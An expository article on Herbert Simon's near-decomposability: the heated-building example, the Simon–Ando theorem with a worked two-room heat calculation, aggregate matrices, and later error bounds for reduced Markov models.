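# Fast dynamics within modules and slow dynamics between them in nearly decomposable systems

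## Weakly coupled modules and Simon's example of the heated building

A nearly decomposable system consists of modules whose parts interact strongly with one another and only weakly with the parts of other modules. Each module settles internally quickly, almost as if it stood alone, and the modules then adjust to one another much more slowly. The mathematics comes from economics, where Ando and Simon (1961) showed in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* that one can describe such a system as a set of independent modules plus a smaller system with one variable per module. Economists who study one market and ignore its weak links to others had been relying on a similar simplification without a proof.

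A year later, Herbert Simon took the idea well beyond economics in a lecture to the American Philosophical Society. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he left out most of the technical detail and looked for the same structure in molecules, organisms and firms. Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*, counts the essay among the papers that every scholar of complex systems should read, because it connects complexity, hierarchy, modularity and near-decomposability.

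### Modules and coupling

Simon defined a hierarchic system as one composed of interrelated subsystems, each of which has subsystems of its own, down to some lowest level. For example, cells form tissues, which form organs, and a book has chapters, which have sections. Simon used "hierarchy" to include systems in which no part gives orders to any other, a wider meaning than the usual one of a chain of command. The choice of lowest level is partly a matter of convenience. An astronomer may treat a star as an elementary part, while a nuclear physicist treats even a single atom as a complex system.

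A module, which Simon called a subsystem, is a group of variables, people or components that interact more strongly with each other than with the rest of the system. Coupling is the strength with which one part affects another. Modules in physics and biology tend to be visible in space, like the organelles in a cell, because things that interact strongly usually lie close together. Social modules are harder to see, because two people in different cities who talk by telephone can be more tightly coupled than two neighbours who share a corridor. Simon proposed finding social modules by charting who talks to whom and looking for dense clusters, regardless of distance.

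Simon used a gas to explain how far modules can be treated as separate. In a thin gas, the forces between molecules are negligible compared with the forces that hold each molecule together, so a physicist can treat each molecule as independent. Simon called such a system decomposable. As the gas is compressed, the molecules begin to affect one another noticeably. At first, the theory of a perfect gas, which assumes no forces between molecules, still gives roughly correct answers. A better approximation treats the gas as nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions between its modules are weak but not negligible.

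Whether a system counts as decomposable or only nearly decomposable depends on how much error an observer will accept and, as the building example shows, on how long the observer waits. In *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, Simon (2002) later defined near decomposability by rates, as a hierarchy in which interaction within components is much faster than interaction between them.

### The insulated building

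Simon's standard illustration, which he took from the 1961 paper, is a building whose outside walls insulate it perfectly. Inside, walls that insulate well but not perfectly separate the rooms, and thin partitions that hardly insulate at all divide each room into cubicles. A thermometer hangs in every cubicle. The rooms are the modules, with strong coupling between cubicles in the same room and weak coupling between rooms.

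At the start, temperatures differ widely between cubicles and between rooms. Several hours later, all the cubicles within any one room have almost the same temperature, but one room may still be much warmer than the next. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

A system is in equilibrium when nothing in it changes unless something disturbs it. Each room reaches a local equilibrium within hours, at a temperature close to the average of its cubicles' starting temperatures. The whole building takes days to reach equilibrium. During that time, each room stays near local equilibrium while its average temperature drifts slowly towards that of the building, so the cubicles of a warm room cool together.

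After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough. The heat that crosses a wall depends on the temperatures on its two sides, and when all the cubicles on one side share a temperature, a reading from any of them gives the rest. The room's average temperature is then an aggregate variable, a single number that describes a whole module in local equilibrium. Before local equilibrium, the average would mislead, since a room averaging 20 degrees might contain one cubicle at 10 and another at 30.

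In *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, Iwasaki and Bhandari point out that engineers routinely make this simplification. Suppose a large resistor joins two banks of capacitors (devices that store electric charge), while low-resistance wires join the capacitors inside each bank. Charge spreads through each bank almost at once but flows slowly between the banks. An engineer can therefore calculate the total charge on each bank, assume that its capacitors share the charge instantly, and get a good approximation with far fewer variables.

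### The table of heat flows

A matrix, or rectangular table of numbers, can describe how heat flows in the building. It has one row and one column for each cubicle, and the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which heat flows between cubicles *i* and *j* per degree of difference in temperature. The entry is zero for two cubicles that share no wall, small for two on opposite sides of a room wall, and large for two separated only by a partition inside a room.

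Simon's invented example has three rooms. Room A has cubicles A1, A2 and A3, room B has B1 and B2, and room C has C1, C2 and C3. The full matrix is eight by eight. The table below groups its entries by room and leaves out the zeros.

| | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Room A** | A1 with A2: 100; A2 with A3: 100 | A1 with B1: 2; A2 with B1: 1; A2 with B2: 1; A3 with B2: 2 | none |
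| **Room B** | the same four links as between A and B above | B1 with B2: 100 | B1 with C1: 2; B1 with C2: 1; B2 with C2: 1; B2 with C3: 2 |
| **Room C** | none | the same four links as between B and C above | C1 with C2: 100; C2 with C3: 100 |

Because the cubicles are listed by room, every 100 falls inside one of the three blocks along the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The entries outside those blocks are 2, 1 or zero. Simon called a matrix of this form nearly decomposable, and wrote ε (epsilon) for the upper bound on the entries outside the blocks, which here is 2. If those entries were all zero, the matrix would be decomposable, and each room would keep its own temperature for ever.

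The order in which the cubicles are listed changes how the matrix looks but not the physics of the building. If the same eight cubicles were listed at random, the large numbers would be scattered over the whole matrix, and a reader might miss the modules. In an unfamiliar system, finding an order that groups the large entries together is often most of the work.

In the short run, while one can ignore the coupling between modules, each module in a nearly decomposable system behaves approximately independently of the others. In the long run, when that coupling governs what happens, a module's behaviour depends on the other modules, but "in only an aggregate way".

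The table shows what "aggregate" means. Once rooms A and B have each settled, the heat passing between them equals the difference between their temperatures multiplied by the sum of the entries that link them, 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6. The total heat room A held at the start still affects room B, but which of room A's cubicles was hottest does not. The two propositions rest on a theorem with its own conditions, but the building illustrates the idea behind them.

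### Modes and eigenvalues

Suppose two cubicles of the same size, one at 24 degrees and the other at 18, exchange heat only with each other. Heat flows from the warmer to the cooler until both reach 21. It is easier to follow their average temperature, which stays at 21, and the difference between them, which shrinks from 6 towards zero, than to follow each temperature separately. The average and the difference do not affect each other, and each has a single rate of change.

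A mode is a pattern of this kind, one that grows, decays or oscillates at a single rate. The eigenvalue is the number that gives the rate. A mode with an eigenvalue of zero stays as it is, like the average of the two cubicles. A negative eigenvalue means decay, and the further the number lies below zero, the faster the decay. If the difference between the cubicles has an eigenvalue of −1 per hour, about 37 per cent of it remains after one hour and about 14 per cent after two. With an eigenvalue of −0.01 per hour, nearly four fifths would remain after a full day. (In other systems a positive eigenvalue means growth, and pairs of complex eigenvalues describe oscillation, as in a swinging pendulum. Heat in a closed building only evens out.)

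Wang's *Linear Algebra and Differential Equations* also introduces the subject with a small network of rooms. Any starting set of temperatures is a sum of modes. The constant mode persists, and each of the others decays at its own rate.

The building in the table has eight cubicles and therefore eight modes. Five consist almost entirely of temperature differences among cubicles in the same room, and these die out fast because heat crosses the partitions easily. Two involve differences between rooms, and these fade slowly because heat has to cross the thick walls. The last is the average temperature of the whole building, which never changes. As Iwasaki and Bhandari explain, the fast-decaying modes matter only in the short run. A long-run analysis can drop them and use fewer variables, which is like keeping only one thermometer in each room.

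A slow mode is present from the beginning. Heat leaks through the room walls from the first minute, while it also flows across the partitions, but at first the leak changes each cubicle's temperature far less than the flow across the partitions does. By the time the leak has changed a room's temperature appreciably, the cubicles in that room have long since reached nearly the same temperature.

### Molecules, firms and planning horizons

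Simon found the same separation of speeds in physics. Small, tightly bound modules vibrate at higher frequencies than the larger systems they make up. He listed typical wave numbers, which are proportional to frequency: from 10² to 10³ per centimetre for the vibrations of molecules, from 10⁴ to 10⁵ for the electrons around an atom, and from 10⁹ upwards for processes in the nucleus. Chemistry also shows how the choice of ε determines what counts as a module. Covalent bonds, which hold the atoms of a molecule together, have energies of about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for hydrogen bonds. If one sets ε just below the strength of a covalent bond, the modules are the molecules.

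Simon knew that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, yet he thought such systems were common in nature. He explained this with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, so an unfinished watch falls apart whenever the telephone interrupts him. Hora builds stable units of about ten parts and combines them, so he loses little work when interrupted. Simon estimated that, with a one per cent chance of interruption at each part, Tempus would need about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora. Complex things mostly have time to form only if they arise from stable modules. In 2002 Simon added that under natural selection nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness much faster than other organisms.

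Simon also allowed that people may see modules everywhere because a complex system without them would exceed what people can remember and calculate, and would largely escape their notice.

Simon considered firms the clearest social case. Employees generally interact more within their department than across departments, and most channels of communication connect a person to a small number of superiors, subordinates and colleagues. Departmental boundaries therefore act much like the walls of the building. Simon presented this as a general observation and gave no measured matrix for any actual firm. He also noted an exception in economics, where household consumption is strongly linked to most other modules.

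*Complex systems*, a blog essay on Simon's paper, disputes the extension of near decomposability to society. It argues that design and natural selection favour modules, but many of the processes that shape a city arose from neither, so social systems are likely to be less decomposable than Simon's examples. Crime, truancy and property values, for instance, affect one another closely, and a zoning board controls only a few of the causes. The objection has force for cities but less for a firm or an engineering project, where somebody did draw the boundaries, though a line on an organization chart does not prove that coupling across it is weak. Simon claimed only that his theories might be relevant to other fields, and thought "application" too strong a word.

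Simon extended the analogy from structure to time, writing that in social systems fast changes probably belong to the modules and slow ones to the larger whole. His example was the general belief that executives plan further ahead the higher they stand in an organization. He added that senior executives probably also have longer meetings at longer intervals. He cited no study for these claims, and the mathematics of heat flow does not imply that a firm will put people who plan far ahead where the slow changes occur.

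No one in Simon's building is in a position to notice the slow changes in temperature. Someone who sits in a single cubicle for an afternoon will see the temperature swing and then steady, and may reasonably conclude that everything has settled. A second observer, who takes over the next morning, also finds a steady reading. Meanwhile the whole room may be cooling by a fraction of a degree an hour, but neither observer has the earlier readings, or those from the room next door, that would reveal it. Heat evens out whether or not anybody is watching, but in a firm or a large engineering project the slow changes may be harmful, and somebody has to act on them. If everyone works on one module for a short time, the slow effects between modules may go unnoticed.

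## The Simon–Ando theorem and a worked example

In Simon's building, temperatures even out within hours inside each room but take days to even out across the whole building. The 1961 theorem derives both speeds from the table of heat flows and shows which entries can be ignored and when. Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, restated the theorem in nearly its original notation after several conversations with Simon. He wanted to analyse programs that queue for the processor and memory of a shared computer, so his version covers stochastic systems, in which the variables are probabilities that add up to one. It also applies to the building, because the cubicles share a fixed amount of heat, and shares of a fixed total behave in the same way as probabilities.

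### Strong blocks and weak links

The theorem applies to systems that change in equal steps of time according to the equation

x(t+1) = Ax(t)

Here x(t) lists the values of all the variables at step t, and the matrix A converts that list into the list for the next step. The equation is linear, so doubling every starting value doubles every later value. One then splits the matrix into two parts:

A = A* + εC

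The matrix A* is block-diagonal, or decomposable in Simon's sense, with one block per module. C contains the pattern of links between modules and the corrections inside the blocks that keep the totals constant. No entry of C is larger than one, so ε is again the upper bound on the links between modules.

A building with two rooms of two cubicles each is small enough to solve completely. Room A has cubicles A1 and A2, room B has B1 and B2, and all four are the same size. Within a room, heat passes at a rate of 1 per hour, which means that for every degree of difference, the warmer cubicle cools at one degree an hour and the cooler one warms at the same rate. Through the wall between the rooms, A1 exchanges heat only with B1, and A2 only with B2, at a rate of 0.01 per hour. At the start, A1 is at 30 degrees, A2 at 20, B1 at 14 and B2 at 16.

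With steps of one hour, each row of A gives the weights for calculating one cubicle's next temperature from the present temperatures of all the cubicles. A1's temperature an hour from now is 56.2 per cent of its own present temperature, plus 42.8 per cent of A2's, 0.56 per cent of B1's and 0.43 per cent of B2's, which comes to 25.6 degrees. (Heat from B2 reaches A1 through A2 or B1.) If the wall insulated perfectly, the weights would be 56.8 per cent for A1, 43.2 per cent for A2 and zero for both cubicles in room B, and these are the entries in A1's row of A*. Measured over one hour, then, ε is about 0.0056.

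### Where the slow modes come from

In a system that moves in steps, an eigenvalue is the factor that multiplies a mode at each step. A mode that decays at rate r per hour, as in the previous section, has the factor e^(−r) over one hour. A factor of 1 means no decay, and smaller factors mean faster decay.

Suppose first that ε is zero. Each module is then closed and loses nothing, so its equilibrium persists as a mode with eigenvalue 1. Its other modes have smaller eigenvalues and die out. A system of N modules therefore has N eigenvalues equal to 1, with a gap between them and the rest.

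When ε rises slightly above zero, the eigenvalues move only a little, because they are the roots of a polynomial whose coefficients depend on the entries of the matrix, and a small change in the coefficients moves the roots only a little. Courtois states that for any margin δ, there is an ε small enough that every eigenvalue of A* has an eigenvalue of A within δ of it. The N eigenvalues that were at 1 therefore stay close to 1. One of them stays exactly at 1 because the total amount of heat is still constant. The other N − 1 now lie just below 1, so their modes decay slowly. The eigenvalues that started well below 1 remain well below it, so their modes still decay fast.

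The two-room building has two modules, so two of its four eigenvalues should lie at or near 1. The table gives each mode's initial size and its pattern of signs over the four cubicles.

| Mode | A1, A2, B1, B2 | Decay rate per hour | Factor per hour | Size at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the building | +, +, +, + | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Difference between rooms | +, +, −, − | 0.02 | 0.980 | 5 |
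| Difference within rooms, same direction | +, −, +, − | 2 | 0.135 | 2 |
| Difference within rooms, opposite directions | +, −, −, + | 2.02 | 0.133 | 3 |

Adding the sizes with their signs gives the starting temperatures. For A1 the sum is 20 + 5 + 2 + 3 = 30, and for A2 it is 20 + 5 − 2 − 3 = 20. The gap between the rooms closes at 0.02 per hour rather than 0.01 because one room cools while the other warms. For the same reason, a difference inside a room closes at 2 per hour rather than 1.

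Courtois also gives the near-1 eigenvalues a probabilistic meaning. The largest eigenvalue of a module's block in the full matrix A is slightly less than 1. It equals the probability that a process which has stayed in the module for a long time will stay there for one more step. He calls this probability the module's cohesiveness. Each room in the example has a cohesiveness of 0.990 per hour, since about 1 per cent of its heat crosses the wall into the other room every hour.

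Fast modes keep nearly the same patterns as in the separate modules, but the slow modes' patterns depend on the links between modules. With a perfect wall between them, room A could stay at 25 degrees and room B at 15 forever, and any other pair of temperatures would last equally well. If the wall leaks even a little heat, only equal temperatures last, and the difference between the rooms becomes a mode that decays. The weak links therefore determine how the modules' equilibria combine, although they barely change the proportions inside each module.

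The theorem states that, for any chosen tolerance, a small enough ε keeps each fast mode's pattern within that tolerance of its pattern in the separate modules. In the slow modes, a small enough ε keeps the values inside each module in the same ratio to one another as in that module's own equilibrium, again within the chosen tolerance. Because ε is chosen to meet the tolerance, the theorem does not establish that a given system with a given coupling is close enough for a given purpose.

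### The four periods

Multiplying by A once moves the system forward one step, so the power Aᵗ moves it forward t steps. This power is a sum with one term for each mode:

Aᵗ = Z₁ + (sum of λᵗZ over the slow modes) + (sum of λᵗZ over the fast modes)

Each Z is a fixed matrix that extracts the contribution of one mode from any starting state, and λ is the eigenvalue of that mode. Z₁ belongs to the mode that persists. Only the powers λᵗ change over time, and they decay toward zero quickly for the fast modes and much more slowly for the slow ones.

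The periods follow from this sum. In *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, Shpak, Stadler and colleagues separate them by four times, T0, T1, T2 and T3, and apply the theorem to evolution. A population first gathers around nearby fitness peaks, each with its cluster of similar genotypes, and only later spreads across the valleys between them. Shpak and colleagues found that a wide range of such landscapes fits the theorem if mutations are rare enough, but that recombination, which mixes genes, makes the conditions hard to meet.

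Until T0, the parts of each module move toward equilibrium with one another. The fast modes account for most of the change, and each module behaves nearly as it would in isolation.

Between T0 and T1 the modules are in local equilibrium. The fast modes have faded, while the powers of the slow eigenvalues are still close to 1, so the system barely changes. In the building, the thermometers within each room show the same temperature during this period, and their readings hardly change.

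After T1 the slow modes have decayed noticeably, and the modules begin to change one another. They interact as aggregates, because the proportions inside each module stay close to local equilibrium while its total rises or falls.

After T3 the slow modes have also faded, and the leading mode, the one with the largest eigenvalue, dominates. For the building, that mode is a uniform temperature.

T2, a more technical boundary between T1 and T3, marks the time after which the remains of the fast modes, including traces that have leaked in from other modules, are negligible beside the slow modes. Courtois omits it, and his three boundaries correspond to T0, T1 and T3. He lists Simon and Ando's names for the four periods: short-run dynamics, short-run equilibrium, long-run dynamics and long-run equilibrium. Shpak and colleagues write in one passage that the leading mode of the whole system dominates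 after T2, but by their own inequality this happens after T3. Courtois agrees with the inequality, and it matches the arithmetic, since differences between modules persist between T2 and T3.

As the coupling strength ε shrinks, T0 barely changes because it depends almost entirely on the modules themselves. T1 and T3, however, increase without limit, and if ε were exactly zero, the system would never leave local equilibrium. Weakening the links can therefore always make the two speeds as distinct as desired.

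Hartfiel (1996) gave a later proof in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, which he described as qualitative, and stated the result in terms of the powers of A. Over a fairly small number of early steps, each diagonal block approaches a matrix whose rows are all identical, so the starting position within the module no longer matters. Over many further steps, the off-diagonal blocks approach multiples of the diagonal block in the same column, and eventually the starting module no longer matters either.

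The two-room building shows both stages. After three hours, the entries linking A1 to itself and to A2 are both close to 0.49, while those linking it to B1 and B2 are both about 0.015. The distribution of heat now depends very little on which cubicle within a room the heat started in, but it still depends strongly on which room. After several hundred hours, all sixteen entries are close to 0.25, so each cubicle holds about a quarter of the heat regardless of where it started.

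### The two rooms hour by hour

The temperature of any cubicle at any time is the sum of the modes in the table, each with its starting size multiplied by its decay since then and taken with its sign for that cubicle. With t in hours, the difference between A1 and A2 is 4e^(−2t) + 6e^(−2.02t) degrees, and the difference between the average temperatures of the two rooms is 10e^(−0.02t) degrees.

| Hours | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Gap between room averages |
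|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.00 | 20.00 | 14.00 | 16.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 25.57 | 24.23 | 14.97 | 15.23 | 9.80 |
| 3 | 24.72 | 24.70 | 15.29 | 15.29 | 9.42 |
| 50 | 21.84 | 21.84 | 18.16 | 18.16 | 3.68 |
| 150 | 20.25 | 20.25 | 19.75 | 19.75 | 0.50 |

After three hours the cubicles in room A differ by only about 0.02 degrees, although they started 10 degrees apart. The gap between the room averages, which also started at 10 degrees, is still 9.4. It falls to 3.7 degrees after 50 hours and 0.5 after 150.

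The values of T0, T1 and T3 for this building depend on the chosen tolerance, here 10 per cent. T0 is just over an hour, when differences within the rooms have fallen to 10 per cent of their starting size. T1 is a little over five hours, when the gap between the rooms has shrunk by 10 per cent, and T3 is about 115 hours, when that gap is down to 10 per cent of its starting size. By T1 the fast modes amount to less than a thousandth of a degree, so T2 adds nothing here. If the wall passed heat at half the rate, T0 would hardly change, but T1 and T3 would double.

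With a stricter tolerance of 1 per cent, the rooms need 2.3 hours to settle, but the gap between them has already shrunk by 1 per cent after half an hour. There is therefore no period when the rooms have settled and the wall can still be ignored. For such a period to exist, the rate across the wall would have to be about 0.002 instead of 0.01, which shows why ε depends on the tolerance in the theorem.

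Someone who treated room A as sealed would predict that both its cubicles reach 25 degrees and stay there. That prediction is 0.3 degrees too high after three hours and more than 3 degrees too high after 50. Nothing that happens inside room A could explain the error.

The example violates one of the theorem's assumptions. The proof that Courtois reproduces requires that the separate modules have no fast eigenvalue in common, but two identical rooms have the same one. As a result, each fast mode in the table covers both rooms instead of belonging mainly to one. The violation has little effect here. If room A were sealed, its cubicles would differ by 0.025 degrees after three hours, compared with 0.024 in the actual building. The rates of 2 and 2.02 are so close that the modes take about 50 hours to diverge noticeably, and by then both have almost completely decayed.

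### The aggregate matrix

Once the modules have settled, a smaller matrix describes how their aggregate variables change. It belongs to the aggregate system in the theorem of Ando and Simon, and its entry for the link from module J to module I is

â(I, J) = sum of a(i, j) × v(j)

The sum covers every part i of module I and every part j of module J. Here a(i, j) is the entry of A for the flow of heat or probability from j to i, and v(j) is the share of module J's total that j holds when J is in local equilibrium. Each link is therefore weighted by the share held at its starting point.

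The weights make a large difference when a module's equilibrium is uneven. For example, a library visitor might spend nine tenths of the time in the reading room and one tenth in the corridor, which has the only exit. While in the corridor, the visitor has a 2 per cent chance of leaving each minute. The overall chance of leaving is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2 per cent per minute, so a visit lasts about 500 minutes on average. Weighting the two places equally would give 1 per cent per minute and an average visit of 100 minutes.

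In the two-room building, each cubicle holds half of its room's heat at equilibrium. The aggregate matrix has 0.990 on the diagonal and 0.010 off it, to three decimals, and its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.980. These are exactly the eigenvalues of the full system's two slowest modes, so the aggregate matrix gives the correct room averages, even during the first hour, before the rooms have settled.

This accuracy comes from symmetry. Every cubicle has the same total link to the other room, so the heat crossing the wall depends only on the two room averages. Shpak and colleagues note that systems with this kind of symmetry, called an equitable partition, allow exact aggregation at all times.

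The symmetry disappears if only A1 and B1 exchange heat across the wall, at a rate of 0.02. The total link between the rooms is the same as before, so the aggregate matrix still predicts a decay rate of 0.02 per hour, but the true slow rate is 0.0198. Since room A loses heat only through A1, A1 stays slightly cooler than A2, and B1 stays slightly warmer than B2. The temperature difference across the link is therefore about 1 per cent smaller than the difference between the room averages, and heat crosses about 1 per cent more slowly than the aggregate matrix predicts.

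After 50 hours, this error makes the predicted gap wrong by little more than a hundredth of a degree. The arrangement of starting temperatures inside the rooms now has a small effect on the gap too. If A1 and A2 swapped starting temperatures, so that the hotter cubicle was the one without a link, the gap after 50 hours would be about 0.04 degrees larger. So Simon's claim that modules affect one another "in only an aggregate way" is an approximation in any building without perfect symmetry.

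Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, related the size of such errors to the strongest coupling between modules and to properties of the modules.

The aggregate matrix also reduces the computation needed to estimate the final equilibrium of a large system. Solving each module alone gives each part's share of its module, and solving the aggregate matrix gives each module's share of the total. Multiplying these two shares gives an estimate of each part's share of the total. In the two-room building, each room ends with half the heat and each cubicle with half of its room's heat, so each cubicle holds a quarter of the total.

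Meyer and Wessell (2010) write in *Stochastic Data Clustering* that Simon and Ando proved that the short run completely determines the long-term equilibrium. This holds if an observer measures the weak links as well as the modules during the short run. Observing only how the modules settle is not enough, because how the total is finally divided among the modules depends on the weak links. Two systems with identical modules but different weak links can settle internally in almost the same way and still end with different amounts in each module.

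Shpak and colleagues compare weighting by local equilibrium with another way to build an aggregate matrix, a least-squares formula that minimizes the squared error over all times, including the period before the modules settle. When each aggregate is a plain total, the least-squares formula gives every part of a module equal weight, like the plain average in the library, so the two methods agree if the equilibrium inside each module is uniform, as it is in the two rooms. In their calculations, the equilibrium weights worked well where the fast and slow speeds were clearly separate, including some cases where the least-squares formula gave completely misleading results. For certain landscapes where the speeds were probably not separate enough, the equilibrium weights failed and the least-squares formula gave reasonable estimates.

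One can repeat the procedure at higher levels. If a poorly conducting duct joins the building to its neighbour, each building becomes a module whose parts are rooms, and each room is a module whose parts are cubicles. In Courtois's analysis of such a hierarchy, the building as a whole starts to settle when one can no longer treat its rooms as separate. The exchange between buildings matters only later, provided each level has much weaker links than the one below it.

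Courtois also reports that Ando and Fisher later extended the theorem to systems in which some modules strongly affect others but receive only weak feedback from them. In the short run, one can ignore the feedback but not the strong one-way influence. In the long run, the feedback again acts through aggregates.

### Decomposing and aggregating

Decomposing a system means analysing each module separately, while aggregating means replacing each module with a single variable. They are easy to confuse because both reduce a large problem to smaller ones. Rogers (1976), in *Aggregation and Decomposition in Population Projection*, illustrates the difference with a demographer who wants to project the population of 265 American metropolitan areas by age group, a calculation too large for the computers of the time. The demographer could decompose the problem by grouping the areas so that few people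 move between groups, then projecting each group separately. Another option is to aggregate, for instance by adding up all the age groups in each area, which loses all detail about age.

Rogers's rule for aggregating without error is that the merged variables must always move together. He adds that real systems almost never meet the conditions for perfect aggregation. In the two-room building, the cubicles of room A break the rule during the first hour, when A1 cools by more than four degrees and A2 warms by more than four. The room's initial average of 25 degrees describes neither cubicle, although symmetry lets one predict the average itself exactly. One can still analyse room A alone during that hour, because the leak through the wall changes its average by only a tenth of a degree.

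After 50 hours, the two cubicles of room A move together so closely that one variable can stand for both. But one can no longer calculate that variable from room A alone, because the room has lost more than three degrees to room B. According to Shpak and colleagues, one can decompose the system but not aggregate it before T0, and can do either between T0 and T1. Once the interaction between modules has become important, one can still aggregate the system but no longer decompose it.

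Meyer and Wessell use the theorem in reverse to find unknown modules. They let a system evolve under a matrix that records how often different methods group each pair of data items together, then look for items whose values have become nearly equal, which indicates that they belong to the same module. In the two-room building, the same method would show which of four unlabelled thermometers share a room, provided they were read at the right time. Grouping the thermometers by their starting temperatures of 30, 20, 14 and 16 would wrongly place A2 with room B. After three hours, two thermometers read 24.7 and two read 15.3, which gives the correct rooms. After three weeks, all four read 20.0, so the rooms can no longer be distinguished.

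## How long modules can be treated as separate

In the two-room building, room A's average temperature after t hours is 20 + 5e^(−0.02t) degrees. A forecast that treats the room as sealed at 25 degrees is therefore too high by

5(1 − e^(−0.02t)) degrees.

The error grows at first by about a tenth of a degree an hour, then levels off, reaching 4.75 degrees after 150 hours. It cannot exceed 5 degrees because the rooms can do no more than reach the same temperature. (If a slow mode grows instead of fading, the error has no such ceiling.)

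### A ratio of rates

In this formula, time appears only in the product 0.02t. If the wall leaked at a tenth of the rate, the error would reach 3.2 degrees after 500 hours instead of 50. If every rate in the building were sixty times higher, the same changes would take minutes instead of hours. The "short run" therefore has no fixed length. It depends on how fast the modules settle compared with how fast they affect one another.

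The worked example used tolerances of 10 per cent and 1 per cent. For any tolerance p, expressed as a fraction, the rooms settle before the wall matters only if the fast rate divided by the slow rate exceeds

ln p / ln(1 − p).

The required ratio is about 22 for a tolerance of 10 per cent, 458 for 1 per cent and 6,900 for 0.1 per cent. The two-room building has a ratio of 100, which is enough for a tolerance of 10 per cent but not for 1 per cent. Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance raises the required ratio more than tenfold.

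An analyst who wants to follow room A only while it settles needs a weaker condition, because the forecast has to hold only until the analyst stops observing. The slow rate multiplied by the observation time must be small.

### What an analyst can hold constant

Economists write *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal", when they hold outside influences constant. *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems* (Fisher and Ando, 1962) explains to political scientists when this is safe. Its examples include economists who study one country with little regard for the rest of the world, and researchers who study group behaviour but neglect the roles members play elsewhere. The division of social science into disciplines relies on the same assumption, because each discipline takes as given some variables that another studies.

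The Simon–Ando theorem lets such an analyst treat the modules as completely separate. How long the results stay valid depends on the question. A forecast of a module's level holds only in the short run, but, as Fisher and Ando point out, the proportions inside the module remain predictable for much longer. After 150 hours, the isolated analysis of room A gives a temperature that is off by 4.75 degrees, but it still correctly predicts that the two cubicles are equally warm. Even if only A1 exchanged heat with the other room, the cubicles would differ by no more than about a tenth of a degree once they had settled.

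The same distinction applies to the group whose members have other roles. In the long run, those outside roles affect how the group behaves as a whole rather than how individuals behave within it. A researcher can therefore keep ignoring them when comparing members with one another, but needs to account for them when predicting what the group will do.

The second theorem, Ando and Fisher's extension, covers systems in which one part strongly influences another and receives only weak feedback. Suppose a closet opens onto a hall with a thousand times its heat capacity. If the closet starts 10 degrees colder, it warms by almost 10 degrees, while the hall cools by about a hundredth of a degree. Someone studying the hall can ignore the closet, but someone studying the closet has to include the hall's temperature as an outside influence.

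Fisher and Ando applied this theorem to arms races, in which each government chooses its armaments in response to past stocks. In some races, countries also respond to the armaments of countries in another race, which hardly respond to theirs. If even one country does this, its whole race depends on the other.

### How large the errors can be

Neither theorem establishes whether the coupling in a particular system is weak enough. In his 1975 error analysis, Courtois related the accuracy of the Simon–Ando approximation to ε and to two properties of the modules. One is their conditioning, which is how much their own modes shift when their entries change slightly. The other is their indecomposability, which is how far each module is from splitting into weakly linked parts.

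Courtois also derived a way to compute estimates to order ε² from the eigenvalues and modes of the separate modules. He showed that the Simon–Ando approximation is optimal for a class of matrices he calls block-stochastic.

An ε² correction improves the prediction for the building with a single link between the rooms. If only A1 and B1 exchange heat across the wall, at rate c, the aggregate matrix predicts that the temperature gap between the rooms closes at rate c. The true rate is 1 + c − √(1 + c²), which the correction approximates as c − c²/2. For c = 0.2, the plain prediction is 0.2, the corrected one is 0.18 and the true rate is 0.1802. Neither prediction is much use at c = 1, where the wall passes as much heat as the partitions. The plain prediction is then 1, the corrected one is 0.5 and the true rate is 0.586.

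In the same building, the error in the aggregate matrix depends on how fast heat moves within each room as well as on ε. For c = 0.02, the error was only about 1 per cent. If the partitions pass heat at 0.1 instead of 1, it rises to about 10 per cent, although the link between the rooms has not changed. Heat now takes longer to reach A1 from A2, so each room behaves less like a single object.

Later researchers made Courtois's approximation more accurate and combined it with iterative methods that converge faster, according to a review of the field in Sledge and Príncipe's *Reduction of Markov Chains using a Value-of-Information-Based Approach* (2019). Sledge and Príncipe also report that Phillips and Kokotovic reached the same aggregate matrix through singular perturbation, a method for separating fast equations from slow ones.

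Recent work gives error bounds for any reduced model, whether or not the original system has modules. Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, study Markov chains, which move at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the present state. A reduced model has fewer states, plus a rule for spreading each one's probability over the original states. If the reduced model is itself a Markov chain, then after k steps

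total error ≤ initial error + k × d.

The total error is the sum, over all the original states, of the absolute difference between the predicted and true probabilities. The quantity d compares two calculations that start from the same state of the reduced model. The first moves the reduced model one step and then spreads the result over the original states. The second spreads the starting state over the original states and then moves the full system one step. The largest total difference between the two results, over all starting states, is d. The bound holds because a step of the full system only moves and mixes probability, which cannot enlarge an existing error, so each step adds at most d. In continuous time, d becomes a rate and t replaces k.

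The bound applies to the two rooms because shares of heat behave like probabilities. In the original symmetric building, d is zero if the reduced model spreads each room's heat evenly. The only error is then the initial one, 0.15 of the total heat, which arises because the cubicles started at different temperatures. The bound stays at 0.15 forever, but the true error falls below 0.001 within three hours because the cubicles' temperatures even out.

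In the building with one link of 0.02, d is 0.02 per hour. If all the heat starts spread evenly through room A, the bound on the error reaches 1 after 50 hours and 2 after 100. No two distributions can have a total difference greater than 2, so from 100 hours on the bound gives no information. The true error never exceeds 0.01 and is about 0.004 after 50 hours.

Michel and Siegle prove that their bound is tight, in the sense that some starting distribution produces an error of exactly d in the first step, or an error that starts to grow at exactly that rate. With the heat in room A, the error starts to grow at this rate, 0.02 per hour. The flow across the partitions stops the growth within about two hours, but the bound does not include that flow, so it is reliable but very pessimistic for a system whose modules settle quickly.

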